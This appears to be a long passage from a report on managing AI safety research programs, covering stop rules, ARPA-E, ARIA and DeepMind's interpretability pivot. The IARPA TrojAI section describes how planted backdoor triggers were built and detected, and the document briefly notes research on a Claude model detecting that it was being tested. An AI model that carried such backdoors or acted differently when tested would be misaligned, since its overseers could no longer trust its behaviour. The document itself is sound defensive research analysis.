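"We will stop if the approach isn't working after nine months" is a useless rule, because a team can always say that its approach is just starting to work. Suppose a team in the hypothetical program hopes to find planted behaviors by reading a model's weights. A usable rule for it might read:

> Nine months after the start, the group that builds the test models will give the team 20 doctored models that the team has not seen. The team will set its tool to flag at most 5 percent of clean models. If the tool finds fewer than 8 of the 20, funding ends unless the manager gives a written reason to continue and the approver accepts it. The manager decides within two weeks. If funding ends, the program pays the team's staff for three more months and the team publishes what it tried.

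Someone outside the team measures the result. The threshold is far below the final target of 90 percent because the question at nine months is only whether the approach deserves more money. The deadline is a calendar date because a rule that applies "once the prototype is ready" would never take effect if the prototype always remained nearly ready.

The rule above rightly lets the manager overrule the result. ARPA-E has no rule that automatically ends a project after, for example, two bad quarters. The National Academies committee that assessed the agency saw this as an advantage, because a lead researcher's illness or family emergency can delay good work for a while. But under the rule above, a manager needs effort and a signature to continue a project, whereas at most funders a manager needs them to stop one.

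Managers setting stop rules most often leave out what happens to the staff. Three months' pay gives staff time to find other work, so the manager is less tempted to keep a failed project going out of kindness. The record of why a project stopped also matters. The Scientist's *Wanted* describes the worry that a researcher whose grant ended early will look unreliable to the next reviewer, and quotes a scientist who wanted the file to explain why the grant ended. The Austrian Science Fund tells applicants to its high-risk program that it accepts failure, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research*. A safety funder could say the same in its call for proposals, which might also reassure bold applicants who would otherwise be put off by a nine-month check.

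### Three different reasons to stop

A project can end because its approach failed, because others will do the work anyway, or because the mission changed and nobody needs the result any longer. Each reason requires a different kind of evidence, and only the first reflects on the team's work.

Official records suggest that technical failure is rarely the stated reason for ending a project early. The Advanced Technology Program (ATP), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran to support risky industrial research, made 768 awards between 1990 and September 2004, and 77 of them ended early. ATP attributed 56 percent of these endings to changes in the companies' strategy, ownership or markets, 12 percent to projects that no longer met its criteria, and only 14 percent to lack of technical progress. That is about 11 projects, or 1.4 percent of all awards. The program may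 have chosen technically sound projects, but the record would look the same if companies with disappointing technology had decided that their strategy had changed, which is easy to do.

The hypothetical program needs a rule for each reason:

| Reason to stop | Sign to watch for | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The approach failed | The team's tool finds fewer than 8 of the 20 planted behaviors | The team publishes its result and may propose a different approach |
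| Others will do it anyway | At two checks in a row, an off-the-shelf model finds as many planted behaviors as the best team | The program stops paying for detectors and spends the rest on harder test models |
| The mission moved | The customers and regulators who were meant to use the detectors can no longer get a model's weights | The manager moves teams to methods that need only a model's answers, and archives the rest |

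The manager can't tell from a team's progress reports whether either of the last two rules has been met, because the team may be doing excellent work either way. Somebody has to look outside the program on fixed dates. Every six months seems reasonable in AI, since DARPA revises AI Forge's list of challenges that often. These two rules also apply to whole lines of work or the entire program, while the nine-month rule applies to one team at a time.

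Instead of setting a threshold, a manager can cut at least one team per phase, as IARPA does. The manager then doesn't have to guess what level of performance is good enough, but this rule would end a good project in a strong group and keep a hopeless one in a weak group. A fixed threshold is safer for a program with a handful of teams.

### What passing or failing reveals

Suppose 10 percent of the hypothetical program's projects are good, meaning that they would eventually produce a working detector, and that the nine-month check passes 80 percent of good projects and 20 percent of bad ones. The chance that a project is good if it passes is

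(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31 percent,

and if it fails,

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 3 percent.

A project that passes the check is still more likely to be bad than good, but the check is very useful. Finishing a project costs $5 million, so continuing the projects that pass costs about $16 million per working detector, while continuing those that fail costs about $185 million. The manager should stop the projects that fail unless a working detector is worth more than about $185 million. About one in 37 of the stopped projects will be a good one, and nobody will be able to tell which.

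A team that fails will often ask for another try. If it passes a second test as accurate as the first, its chance of being good returns to the original 10 percent. Suppose the program gave every failing team three more months, at about $330,000 each, and then continued those that passed. The retests and continued projects would cost about $65 million per working detector, compared with about $29 million for starting new projects and giving them the same nine-month check. The money is better spent on new ideas as long as there are more of them and enough time to finish. Late in a three-year program there may not be enough time, and a retest then makes more sense.

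The calculation assumes that the retest is independent of the original test. It also treats the 80 and 20 percent as given, although the manager partly chooses them. Suppose that after nine months a good approach finds half of the planted behaviors on average and a bad one finds 30 percent. With 20 test models and a threshold of 8, a good team passes 87 percent of the time and a bad one 23 percent. Raising the threshold to 9 lowers these to 75 and 11 percent. Because one test model makes such a difference, a manager should not read much into a score of 7 as opposed to 8. Using 40 models with a threshold of 16 gives 92 and 12 percent, which improves on both of the original figures. This is another reason to spend money on test models early.

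A stricter check isn't always better. If a check passed only half of the good projects and 5 percent of the bad ones, each project that passed would have a 53 percent chance of being good. But with ten starts, the chance of getting at least one working detector would be 40 percent, compared with 56 percent under the looser check. Since the program can afford to continue four projects, it should accept some bad ones to avoid losing good ones.

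### How ARPA-E changes and ends projects

ARPA-E's program directors can end a project at any time, and can also lengthen, shorten, enlarge or shrink it. Using the agency's internal data, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold 'em* that staff change projects often, especially their timelines, and that they do so more in response to poor performance than to strong performance.

Goldstein and Kearney also compared projects that the staff had cut with uncut projects that ended up a similar size. The cut projects were less likely to produce short-term research results. This could be because directors cut the right projects, or because the cuts themselves did damage, for example when a team had to abandon a three-year plan after two years. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management, combined with a willingness to take risks when choosing projects, can make public research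 money more productive. Their evidence shows that directors react to bad news, but nobody knows what the cut projects would have produced with their full budgets.

In an earlier analysis for the National Academies committee, the two researchers found that the average award was $2.3 million and that directors added an average of $0.2 million to a project's budget and half a year to its schedule. Azoulay and colleagues point out that ARPA-E expanded budgets and timelines more often than it cut them. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the database did not flag edits to a milestone's target or date.

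Directors ended 25 of 440 projects early, or 6 percent. The National Academies committee describes all 440 as completed, but elsewhere counts only 234 that had finished by the end of 2015. If the 25 all came from those 234, the rate is closer to 11 percent. Each quarter, directors rate a project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major ones and may not recover. About 39 percent of projects had at least one red quarter, so either way, directors let most projects that got into serious trouble continue. Of the 25 they ended, 22 were red in their final quarter.

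The committee also reported how ratings moved from one quarter to the next:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A third of projects rated red improved within three months, but this may not be a good reason for patience. A green rating means only that a project is meeting its milestones, and the director may have just made them easier. The committee found that changes in milestones and ratings tended to occur together but could not determine which caused the other. A funder copying ARPA-E should therefore let managers adjust ordinary milestones freely but require the approver's signature to change a stop rule's threshold.

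The U.S. Code's *Title 42* makes ARPA-E's head responsible for judging programs by technical milestones and for "terminating programs" that are not achieving their goals. Program directors are responsible for recommending that the agency restructure or end projects. The National Academies committee describes this as an "authority and obligation." *Insight Issue 2* (2022), a magazine from the cable company Prysmian, quotes a blunter instruction from Congress to begin research fast and to end or reshape a project "just as quickly" when it misses its milestones. That instruction is not in the statute, which sets no dates or thresholds and leaves the agency to decide when to stop. The statute also authorizes an outside evaluation that may recommend closing ARPA-E.

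### Why people keep going

Even venture capital firms, which have their own money at stake and invest in rounds so that they can walk away, can have trouble stopping. Isin Guler's *Throwing Good Money after Bad?* (2007) used interviews and investment records to study American venture capital. It found that the more rounds a firm had already taken part in, the less likely it was to end an investment, even though the expected returns were falling.

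Guler explains this mostly by investors' relationships with other people. A partner who championed a company has to answer to colleagues if the firm drops it. Several firms usually invest together, and one that pulls out may damage its relations with the rest. A firm also has to explain its losses to the investors who supply its money. Similar pressures apply to safety grantmakers, who work in a small field and keep meeting the same researchers. Grantmakers also have less reason to stop than these firms do, because a bad grant never shows up as a financial loss.

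The drug company AstraZeneca changed its approach after reviewing its own failures. In 2014, David Cook and colleagues described what had happened to the company's small-molecule drug projects between 2005 and 2010. The company had been setting goals for the number of drug candidates, which encouraged teams to move weak ones forward. It replaced these goals with five questions that each project had to answer: whether it had the right biological target, the right exposure in the right tissue, the right safety, the right patients and the right commercial potential. In a 2018 follow-up, Paul Morgan and colleagues reported that the share of candidates that got from nomination to the end of late-stage trials had risen from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016.

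That is roughly one success for every five candidates, up from one in 25. Nearly everyone involved in both papers worked for the company, and the company changed several things at once, including which targets it chose. A success rate also rises when a company drops weak candidates before it starts counting, even if it produces no more drugs. Drugs per dollar would be a better measure, but it takes much longer to establish. Still, the case supports one practical lesson: a funder that rewards managers for the number of projects they keep alive, or praises them for a low failure rate, will get managers who don't stop projects.

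Goldstein and Kearney's earlier analysis of ARPA-E found no relationship between a change of program director and early termination, although a new director, with no past decisions to defend, might be expected to stop more projects. The analysis included only 25 terminations, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the hypothetical program shouldn't rely on its mid-program handover to end bad projects. The outgoing manager should decide which projects to stop before leaving, because the successor will need months to learn which ones are bad.

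### ARIA drops an £18 million grant

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program is the clearest case in AI safety of stopping work because others would do it anyway. The program was meant to produce a set of mathematical tools for writing specifications and proofs, and specialized AI systems that could use them. ARIA intended to give one organization £18 million to develop the AI. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. It issued the call for the main grant on June 25, 2025.

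As the deadline for applications approached, the program's director, David Dalrymple, had come to doubt that the grant was worth making. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with ARIA, he says that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected when it came out. The evaluator METR's measurements of how long a task each model could complete were also higher than expected. Dalrymple stresses that he was responding to a trend over four or five models. By then he expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to produce.

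Dalrymple mentioned to the program's technical specialist, Nora Ammann, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron, that he would more likely than not select nobody. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realized this was possible, and quickly agreed. They called the chief executive, Ilan Gur, who said, "Great, let's do it." ARIA published the interview on November 28.

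The decision took one conversation and one phone call, which few public funders could match. ARIA then took longer to work out what to do instead. It widened the tools' scope from controlling physical systems, such as power networks, to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof of its security, to protect the internet connections that power grids and air traffic control now rely on. He chose computing partly because researchers get results there sooner. ARIA also planned to release the tools openly so that AI companies could train models on them. A program that checks proofs is harder for a model to fool than a set of test cases, because a proof has to cover every case.

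A year later, ARIA has a rolling call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks what they build. ARIA expects them to use AI to write proofs that would otherwise be infeasible, so it is acting on the forecast that led it to cancel the grant.

Nobody was applying a stop rule. Stopping came up because Dalrymple happened to share his doubts with someone senior enough to suggest it. Had he kept quiet, ARIA would probably have reviewed a full set of applications and then rejected them all, wasting its own time and the applicants' effort. With a rule, ARIA could have considered stopping in the summer. For example, it could have written a fixed set of proof tasks in January and announced that it would cancel the grant if a commercial model completed half of them by August. Applicants would have known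 the risk before they spent months on proposals, and outsiders could now check whether the decision was right.

The decision to stop can also be criticized. ARIA had wanted the £18 million organization to have unusually strong governance, so that its decisions would stay tied to the public interest. Commercial models can supply the technical ability but not the governance. Anyone who thought governance was the main point of the grant would say that ARIA stopped because others would do only half of the work. A rule for this kind of stop should therefore list everything the project was meant to provide, and the manager should check whether someone else will provide each item.

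### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped for the other reason, that an approach wasn't working. For several years much of the field had worked on sparse autoencoders. When a language model processes text, its internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, x, that means nothing to a person. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and approximates the activity as

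x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where all but a few of the weights f are zero. Researchers hoped that each pattern would correspond to an idea a person could recognize, so that reading off the few active ones would reveal what the model was thinking about.

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested them indirectly in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems, SAEs should already help with some easier problem. They wanted a task that anyone could measure, that people outside interpretability cared about, and where SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting when a user has harmful intentions, and tested their detectors on "jailbreaks," tricks for getting around a model's safeguards,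 that were absent from the training data.

They compared a detector that used a few of the autoencoder's patterns with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on x. They had hoped the autoencoder would at least come close, but the linear probe was better. The autoencoder's one success was revealing misleading regularities in the team's data. The team cleaned these up before the comparison and acknowledges that this helped the linear probe.

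Smith and colleagues call this result disheartening but not enough on its own to change their direction. Other groups had also been disappointed when they used autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and the few successes were in narrow or artificial settings. The team thought a real breakthrough would be easier to find uses for. In March 2025 it announced that it would give the work lower priority, at least for now.

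Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed the reasoning. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might lose this contest, because a detector limited to a few concepts won't necessarily handle unfamiliar data better. If so, the result is weak evidence about autoencoders, but it is a warning that the whole field had chosen a task where understanding a model's internals was never likely to help much. Marks had wanted detectors in which a person uses their understanding of the patterns to exclude the misleading ones. A member of the team replied that if simple probes work on a task people care about and autoencoders don't, that still counts against autoencoders.

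Given Marks's point, a manager writing a stop rule should ask supporters of the approach, before running the test, whether they accept it as fair and what they would conclude from a failure. If a failure would only make them doubt the test, it is the wrong test. Still, supporters can always find something wrong with a test that their approach fails, so the DeepMind team was right not to wait for everyone to agree.

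Over the rest of the year, the Google DeepMind team went further, moving from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team picks problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measures progress on tasks that stand in for them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk from that December, the team's leader cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model detected that it was being tested, in which a simple way of adjusting the model's internal activity had beaten more complex methods. The team kept its people and skills and changed what they worked on, which is probably the least disruptive way to stop a line of research. An outside funder can do something similar by letting a team that has failed a check propose a new approach before its three months' pay runs out.

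The public explanation also let other researchers see which results had persuaded the team and argue about each of them. Someone who later fixes one of the problems will know what they have to beat.

### Stopping the wrong work

Katalin Karikó's work on messenger RNA is the usual warning against stop rules. The University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995 after she repeatedly failed to win grants. Ten years later, she and Drew Weissman published a way to alter the molecule so that it provoked much less of an immune reaction. Both messenger RNA vaccines against COVID-19 use that kind of alteration, and she and Weissman won a Nobel Prize in 2023. *Funding Risky Research*, which uses Karikó's story as an example, warns that universities judge scientists partly on their ability to win grants, so a rejection can end a career as well as a project. But Karikó's obstacle was repeated rejection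 by reviewers, not a stop rule, and the research survived because she carried on anyway.

DARPA's speech program is closer to a true stop. In 1971 the agency began a five-year effort to build computers that could understand connected speech from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with an error rate below 10 percent. By 1976 Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, had met the target, but DARPA declined to fund a follow-on program. It had some grounds, since Harpy was slow and could handle only sentences from a narrow artificial grammar. But Harpy drew on a statistical approach that later became standard for speech recognition. DARPA returned to the subject in the 1980s, and speech became one of the successes of its Strategic Computing program. The gap probably did less harm than it might have, because IBM and others had kept working on statistical methods.

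In both examples, someone else kept the research going. If a funder stops a good line of work and nobody continues it, no one finds out that stopping was a mistake. We therefore can't tell from the famous cases how often funders wrongly stop research, and the true rate could be much higher or lower than the one in 37 calculated above.

The mistake is most likely where early results are a poor guide to later ones. *Funding Risky Research* reports a finding by Jian Wang and colleagues that highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited 1 percent in the first three years after publication, but nearly twice as likely after 15 years. A stop rule based on citations after three years could therefore end projects whose papers would later be among the most cited. A rule based on a direct test of the method avoids this problem if the test resembles the real use.

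Stopping a project may also make people less willing to try novel work next. *Funding Risky Research* describes research in which young scientists who narrowly missed a European grant became less likely to write novel papers than those who won. These scientists had lost a competition, not an existing grant, but someone whose project has just ended could easily react the same way.

Adding a restart condition to the stop rule is an easy precaution. When the manager ends a project, the team writes down what would have to change before the project is worth trying again, such as "a method that reads the weights of a large model in under a day." The program keeps the code, data and notes, and somebody checks the list of conditions once a year. In the Manhattan Project, Oppenheimer closed the plutonium gun work in a way that let the team restart within a month. Keeping a software project ready to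 restart takes almost no effort. AI agents make doing so more valuable because they can quickly rerun old experiments on each new generation of models.

### When stopping is political

Officials can also use the power to end a grant early as a punishment. On October 2, 2025, the US Department of Energy announced that it was ending 321 awards to 223 projects, worth about $7.56 billion. ARPA-E had made some of the awards. The department said it had reviewed the projects individually and found that they didn't serve the country's energy needs or make economic sense. Those would be legitimate reasons to stop, but the terminated awards were overwhelmingly in states that had voted against President Trump in 2024. In January 2026 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled in a suit by the city of St. Paul and several other grant recipients that the department had violated the Constitution by choosing which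 awards to end on that basis.

The harm extended beyond the federal money. *The High Cost of Retreat*, from the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that supported many of these investments, notes that partners were paying up to half of a project's cost. Its estimates include both the announced cuts and others that the department was considering. By those estimates, California would lose the most, at $3.6 billion, followed by Texas at $1.6 billion, and six of the ten hardest-hit states voted for Trump. The wider cuts would therefore have done more damage than the announced ones alone, but followed party lines much less closely.

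A review can hurt projects even if it ends few of them. In 2017 the Energy Department reviewed whether its pending awards, including ARPA-E's, fit the new administration's priorities. GAO's *Department of Energy* found that the uncertainty delayed projects and made it harder for teams to hire and keep staff. A small team can't hold a job open for a good candidate while officials decide whether its project fits those priorities.

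A safety program could easily become a target. Suppose the hypothetical program is publicly funded, and one of its detectors finds a planted behavior in a model from a company that ministers are keen to promote. An official who wanted to end the work could say that priorities had changed instead of giving the real reason.

Of the three reasons to stop, "the mission moved" is the easiest to abuse because it needs no test result, so it should have the strictest procedure. The contract can say that the funder may invoke it only for a whole program or line of work, never for a single team, and only at the scheduled six-month reviews. The funder should have to publish which fact about the intended users has changed, give three months' notice and pay for commitments the team has already made. A government can still cut a program without following these rules, but it will have to break a written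 agreement in public, and the teams will be able to use that agreement in court.

These protections shouldn't cover a project that has failed its nine-month check. If every stop required three months' notice and a published justification, managers would go back to extending everything. For every project it ends, the hypothetical program can publish one short record of the test result and the manager's reasons. This would keep both kinds of decision workable and make a run of terminations without test results easy to spot.

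## Testing the results and getting them used

A stop rule depends on someone trustworthy measuring the result that triggers it. In the nine-month rule for the hypothetical detection program, the group that builds the test models takes that measurement. A team that tests its own detector chooses which models to try, decides which bad runs were bugs, and stops when the score looks good. Even if it does all of this honestly, it may report a score that nobody else can reproduce.

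Explainable AI, a DARPA program that ran from 2017 to 2021, paid teams to build systems that could explain their decisions to users. The teams designed and ran most of the user studies themselves. The program's managers, David Gunning and Matt Turek, reviewed it with two colleagues in 2021 and reported that about 12,700 people had taken part in the studies. They found that users liked explanations, but that explanations improved users' work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and that complicated ones could get in the way. These findings are fairly believable because the managers had no reason to invent unflattering results about their own program. But each team had chosen its own task and users, so nobody could rank the teams' methods.

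HACMS, Kathleen Fisher's program on provably secure vehicles, hired outside attackers, who easily took over a small drone at the start. After 18 months, the attackers had six weeks and the source code but could not take over the drone. The proofs ruled out whole classes of bugs, but they depended on assumptions that the attacks tested on a real machine.

### How TrojAI tested its teams

TrojAI, IARPA's program on behaviors planted in AI models, is the closest precedent for the hypothetical program. IARPA started it in 2020 and added a second phase in 2022. Its final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). TrojAI's imagined user has received a finished model from a supplier and can't see how the supplier trained it.

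The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests, with help from Johns Hopkins University, Carnegie Mellon University and Sandia National Laboratories. For each round, the testers trained models and planted behaviors in about half of them. They published some of the models for practice and withheld the rest as a test set and, in most rounds, a separate holdout set. Teams packaged their detectors as software, and NIST ran them on machines with no internet connection. Outside researchers could also submit detectors, and scores went onto a public leaderboard.

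Withholding the models stopped people from solving the problem by hand. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, though, so a patient team could still have learned about the test set from changes in its score. The holdout set was meant to catch this. After the first round, NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) announced that several teams had also met the success criteria on the holdout models. A later analysis of an image round found that some detectors did much better on the practice models than on the withheld ones. They did about as well on the holdout set as on the test set, so the teams hadn't been using their scores to tune detectors to the test set.

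The testers also had to make sure that a planted behavior was the only thing for teams to detect. An inaccurate model makes strange mistakes that can look like sabotage, so they tried to make all the models accurate. In image rounds, a colored shape on a traffic sign might make a model misread the sign. In training, the testers also put the shape on correctly labeled signs it was not meant to affect, so that the model would learn to misread only the intended signs. Once teams were looking for small suspicious patches, the testers introduced triggers that changed the color of the whole picture.

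False alarms were a problem throughout. Clean models also learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these just like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call them "natural" trojans. A buyer might want to know about them, but a test that labels these models clean will penalize a detector for flagging them.

### What the scores mean

The teams converged on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it got worse as models got larger. Trigger inversion picks an output an attacker might want, searches for a small change to the input that produces it every time, and flags the model as suspicious if such a change is too easy to find. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

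NIST's first scoring rule penalized confident mistakes heavily, and teams spent much of their time adjusting their stated probabilities instead of improving detection. The program switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen doctored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An ROC-AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A detector can have a high ROC-AUC and still miss the hypothetical program's 90 and 5 percent target. Suppose a detector ranks 6 percent of clean models, perhaps ones with natural trojans, above every doctored model, and ranks the other clean models below all of them. Its ROC-AUC is 0.94, but at a 5 percent false-alarm limit it flags only clean models.

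Most detectors are less perverse. If the suspicion scores of clean and doctored models follow bell curves of equal width, then

share caught at 5 percent false alarms = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Meeting the 90 and 5 percent target then takes a ROC-AUC of about 0.98. The table applies the formula to one TrojAI team's weight-analysis results, as Reese and colleagues report them. The last column is an estimate that depends on the bell-curve assumption.

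| What the tested models did | ROC-AUC | Estimated share caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Detected malware, first round | 0.99 | 95% |
| Detected malware, second round | 0.99 | 95% |
| Detected malware, third round | 0.72 | 21% |
| Played simple games, first round | 0.99 | 95% |
| Played simple games, second round | 0.95 | 75% |
| Processed text | 0.95 | 75% |
| Found objects in images | 0.75 | 24% |

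So a good TrojAI detector probably met the hypothetical target on some kinds of small model and missed it badly on others. NIST's *Results* warns that leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset tested and don't indicate general quality. When the test teams ran detectors from one image round on models from two other rounds, most did noticeably worse, although one team's later entries declined less.

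### Large language models

The evidence is thin for language models, the subject of the hypothetical program. Of the 19,264 models in TrojAI's rounds, only 194 were large language models, and the largest had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than many of today's models. In the first round with large language models, the top four teams all scored a perfect 1.0, but the test set had only 12 models. If half were doctored, a detector that catches 61 percent of doctored models would catch all six about one time in twenty.

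Those planted behaviors were also unusually reliable, because NIST had admitted only models whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. An attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly doesn't need it to work every time. When the testers ran the same four detectors on models with less reliable triggers, some did much worse, and the worst did no better than guessing. In an earlier round with smaller text models, the same change hardly mattered, and the median drop was less than 0.05.

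Small choices by the testers made a large difference elsewhere too. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon trained simple classifiers to recognize, from a language model's internal activity, that a planted behavior was about to happen. The classifiers averaged 0.998 when the testers had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. Detecting these behaviors was easier than finding an unknown one, since the researchers knew the triggers.

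Removing a planted behavior turned out to be harder than detecting it. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack it eliminated by the share of ability the model kept. In a snapshot of the language-model leaderboard, the best entry scored 0.52 out of 1. An entry with the same name as NIST's sample code came third of seven, with 0.45. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved and that today's largest models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

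That is discouraging for a three-year program with a 90 percent target, but it also suggests the problem is worth the money. The hypothetical program's manager could take several things from TrojAI:

- **Size the final exam before paying for it.** To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector catches at least 90 percent, the testers need 29 doctored models and no misses. To show that it flags at most 5 percent of clean models, they need 59 clean ones and no false alarms, or 93 if they allow one. Models built from the same original by the same recipe are not fully independent, so the real numbers should be higher.
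- **Fix the alarm level in advance.** Each team should choose its threshold on practice models and keep it for the exam. A buyer with one model to check needs a yes or a no, and can't use a ranking.
- **Let the testers fight back.** After the main exam, the people planting behaviors should study the winning detector and try to get past it. TrojAI's authors list such adaptive attacks as work still to do.
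- **Keep the teams' software.** NIST's collection let the test teams combine detectors from rival groups, and the combinations beat those built from one group's work, though the gain didn't always survive on holdout models.

### Whether anyone uses the results

A detector that passes its tests still needs a user. DARPA calls handing a result over to the people who will use it "transition." In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), GAO reviewed 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, but it couldn't calculate a reliable transition rate because DARPA had defined and assessed their outcomes inconsistently.

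An older count is more favorable to DARPA. *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, a 2001 Potomac Institute study that DARPA funded, found that more than 120 DARPA products had reached military systems in forty years, with about five a year in the last decade of that period. If that rate had held, GAO's 150 programs would have produced about 25 products, or one for every six programs. This is a very rough comparison across different decades, but the result falls within the 5 to 30 percent range that Russell gives as the unofficial consensus on how often ARPA programs succeed.

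Other Pentagon programs report much higher transition rates. GAO found an average of over 70 percent among programs set up to move technology into use, but about a quarter of their projects had gone to organizations such as test centers for more development, and most of the programs stopped tracking a technology after the handover. GAO also found that half of 44 completed projects in another Pentagon program had transitioned. These programs mostly take on technology that is nearly finished, so a safety program that starts from early research should expect a lower rate.

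GAO also studied ten of the DARPA programs, chosen at random, to see what helped get their results used. The two most important factors were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a research area where DARPA had a sustained interest. Ten cases can't establish much, but the finding is useful because both factors were generally visible when a program started, so a manager can check for demand before spending anything.

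GAO recommended that DARPA assess plans for moving technology into use at its regular reviews, train managers more, and share more technical data. The Pentagon declined, and GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented. DARPA puts radical invention first and leaves the move into use to individual managers. This probably works for DARPA because the armed forces have large budgets for buying what it invents, but AI safety has no such buyer.

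### Patents without an edge in the market

ARPA-E gave its teams more help with commercialization, and the results are mixed. In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues compared 25 start-ups that won awards in 2010 with 1,262 other young clean-energy companies, adjusting for age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture funding. The ARPA-E companies later filed about twice as many successful patent applications as similar firms (plausible range 1.5 to 3.2 times).

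The companies ARPA-E funded did no better than similar firms at raising venture capital, surviving, or getting acquired or listed on a stock exchange. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that ARPA-E hadn't fully solved the "valley of death," the period between a research grant and a product, when few investors will invest. With only 25 companies, the study could easily have missed a real advantage. Its estimates for venture funding range from 0.7 to 5.1 times as much as similar firms.

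The patent result has a different weakness. More than half of the winners already had patents and venture funding in 2010, against 38 and 18 percent of the rejected applicants, respectively. Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for this but couldn't rule out that ARPA-E's directors had chosen the more inventive firms. The winners also had better business results than the rejected applicants, which could reflect either ARPA-E's help or its choice of companies.

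TrojAI has a similar gap. Kristopher Reese, its manager, told SIGNAL Media that its teams had produced just over 150 publications and that outsiders were using its data. In discussing commercial and government impact, the final report warns about doctored models but names no organization that has adopted one of the detectors. The papers and datasets are valuable to researchers, but they don't show that anyone checks a model before buying it.

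### Securing a user before the program starts

The companies that build advanced models are the most obvious users of safety research because they have the engineers to put a result into practice within weeks. But a company that finds a planted behavior in its own model may not want to disclose it, and it won't share a tool that gives it an advantage. Evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute are easier partners for a detector, since testing other people's models is their job, though they depend on the companies for access. Regulators can make a test compulsory, but they need one that a company's lawyers can't easily challenge. Organizations that run or host other people's models have the strongest interest in a detector but often the least expertise.

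For the hypothetical program, an evaluator is probably the best first user, with a company that hosts models as the second. Before the call for proposals goes out, the manager should ask each of them for a few specific things in writing:

1. The name of the person who would run the detector.
2. The false-alarm rate they could live with, and what they would do after an alarm.
3. Real models, or at least realistic ones, to test on.
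4. Who would pay to maintain the detector after year three.

A user who can't answer the second question isn't ready to use a detector, even if they wrote an enthusiastic letter of support. An offer of staff time is better evidence of demand than praise.

Involving users this early can skew the choice of problems. Russell warns that an agency's advocates often want useful technology within months, which pushes it toward problems with ready solutions. A lab's safety team is likely to ask for help with this year's model. The manager can limit this pressure by letting users shape the test conditions and the tolerable error rates but still choosing the problem and the teams. AI Forge gave users more influence by letting companies help choose the problems, which should make adoption easier.

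### Success when nothing happens

Even if the detector works and people use it, a period without disasters caused by doctored models is very weak evidence that the program deserves credit. As an illustration, assume that doctored models would cause a serious incident about once in ten years, and that a good detector in wide use would halve that rate. The chance of three years without an incident would then be 74 percent without the detector and 86 percent with it. It would take 46 years without an incident for the evidence to favor "the detector works" over "the detector is useless" by ten to one.

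Airport security has the same difficulty. X-ray systems insert fake images of weapons among the real luggage to check that screeners are paying attention. The hypothetical program could similarly arrange with a user to slip doctored models into the user's normal queue without telling the staff. A detector that meets the target would catch such a model 90 percent of the time, while a useless one that flags 5 percent of all models would catch it 5 percent of the time. A single catch is therefore 18 times as likely with the working detector, which makes it much stronger evidence than decades in which no doctored model turns up.

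These checks measure whether the defense would work, not how many attacks it deterred or how many there would have been. A program can also record decisions that changed because of a result, such as a lab's decision to delay a release or a demand that a supplier explain itself. It shouldn't count alarms, because a worse detector can raise more of them.

### Safety results that make AI more capable

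Some safety research also helps people build stronger or more profitable AI. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes it toward the ones they prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work, and OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT. Critics think this sped up the race to build powerful systems. Paul Christiano, one of the method's main developers, has argued that the work was still worth doing, because others would soon have found such a simple technique and researchers needed to move on to studying its harder failures.

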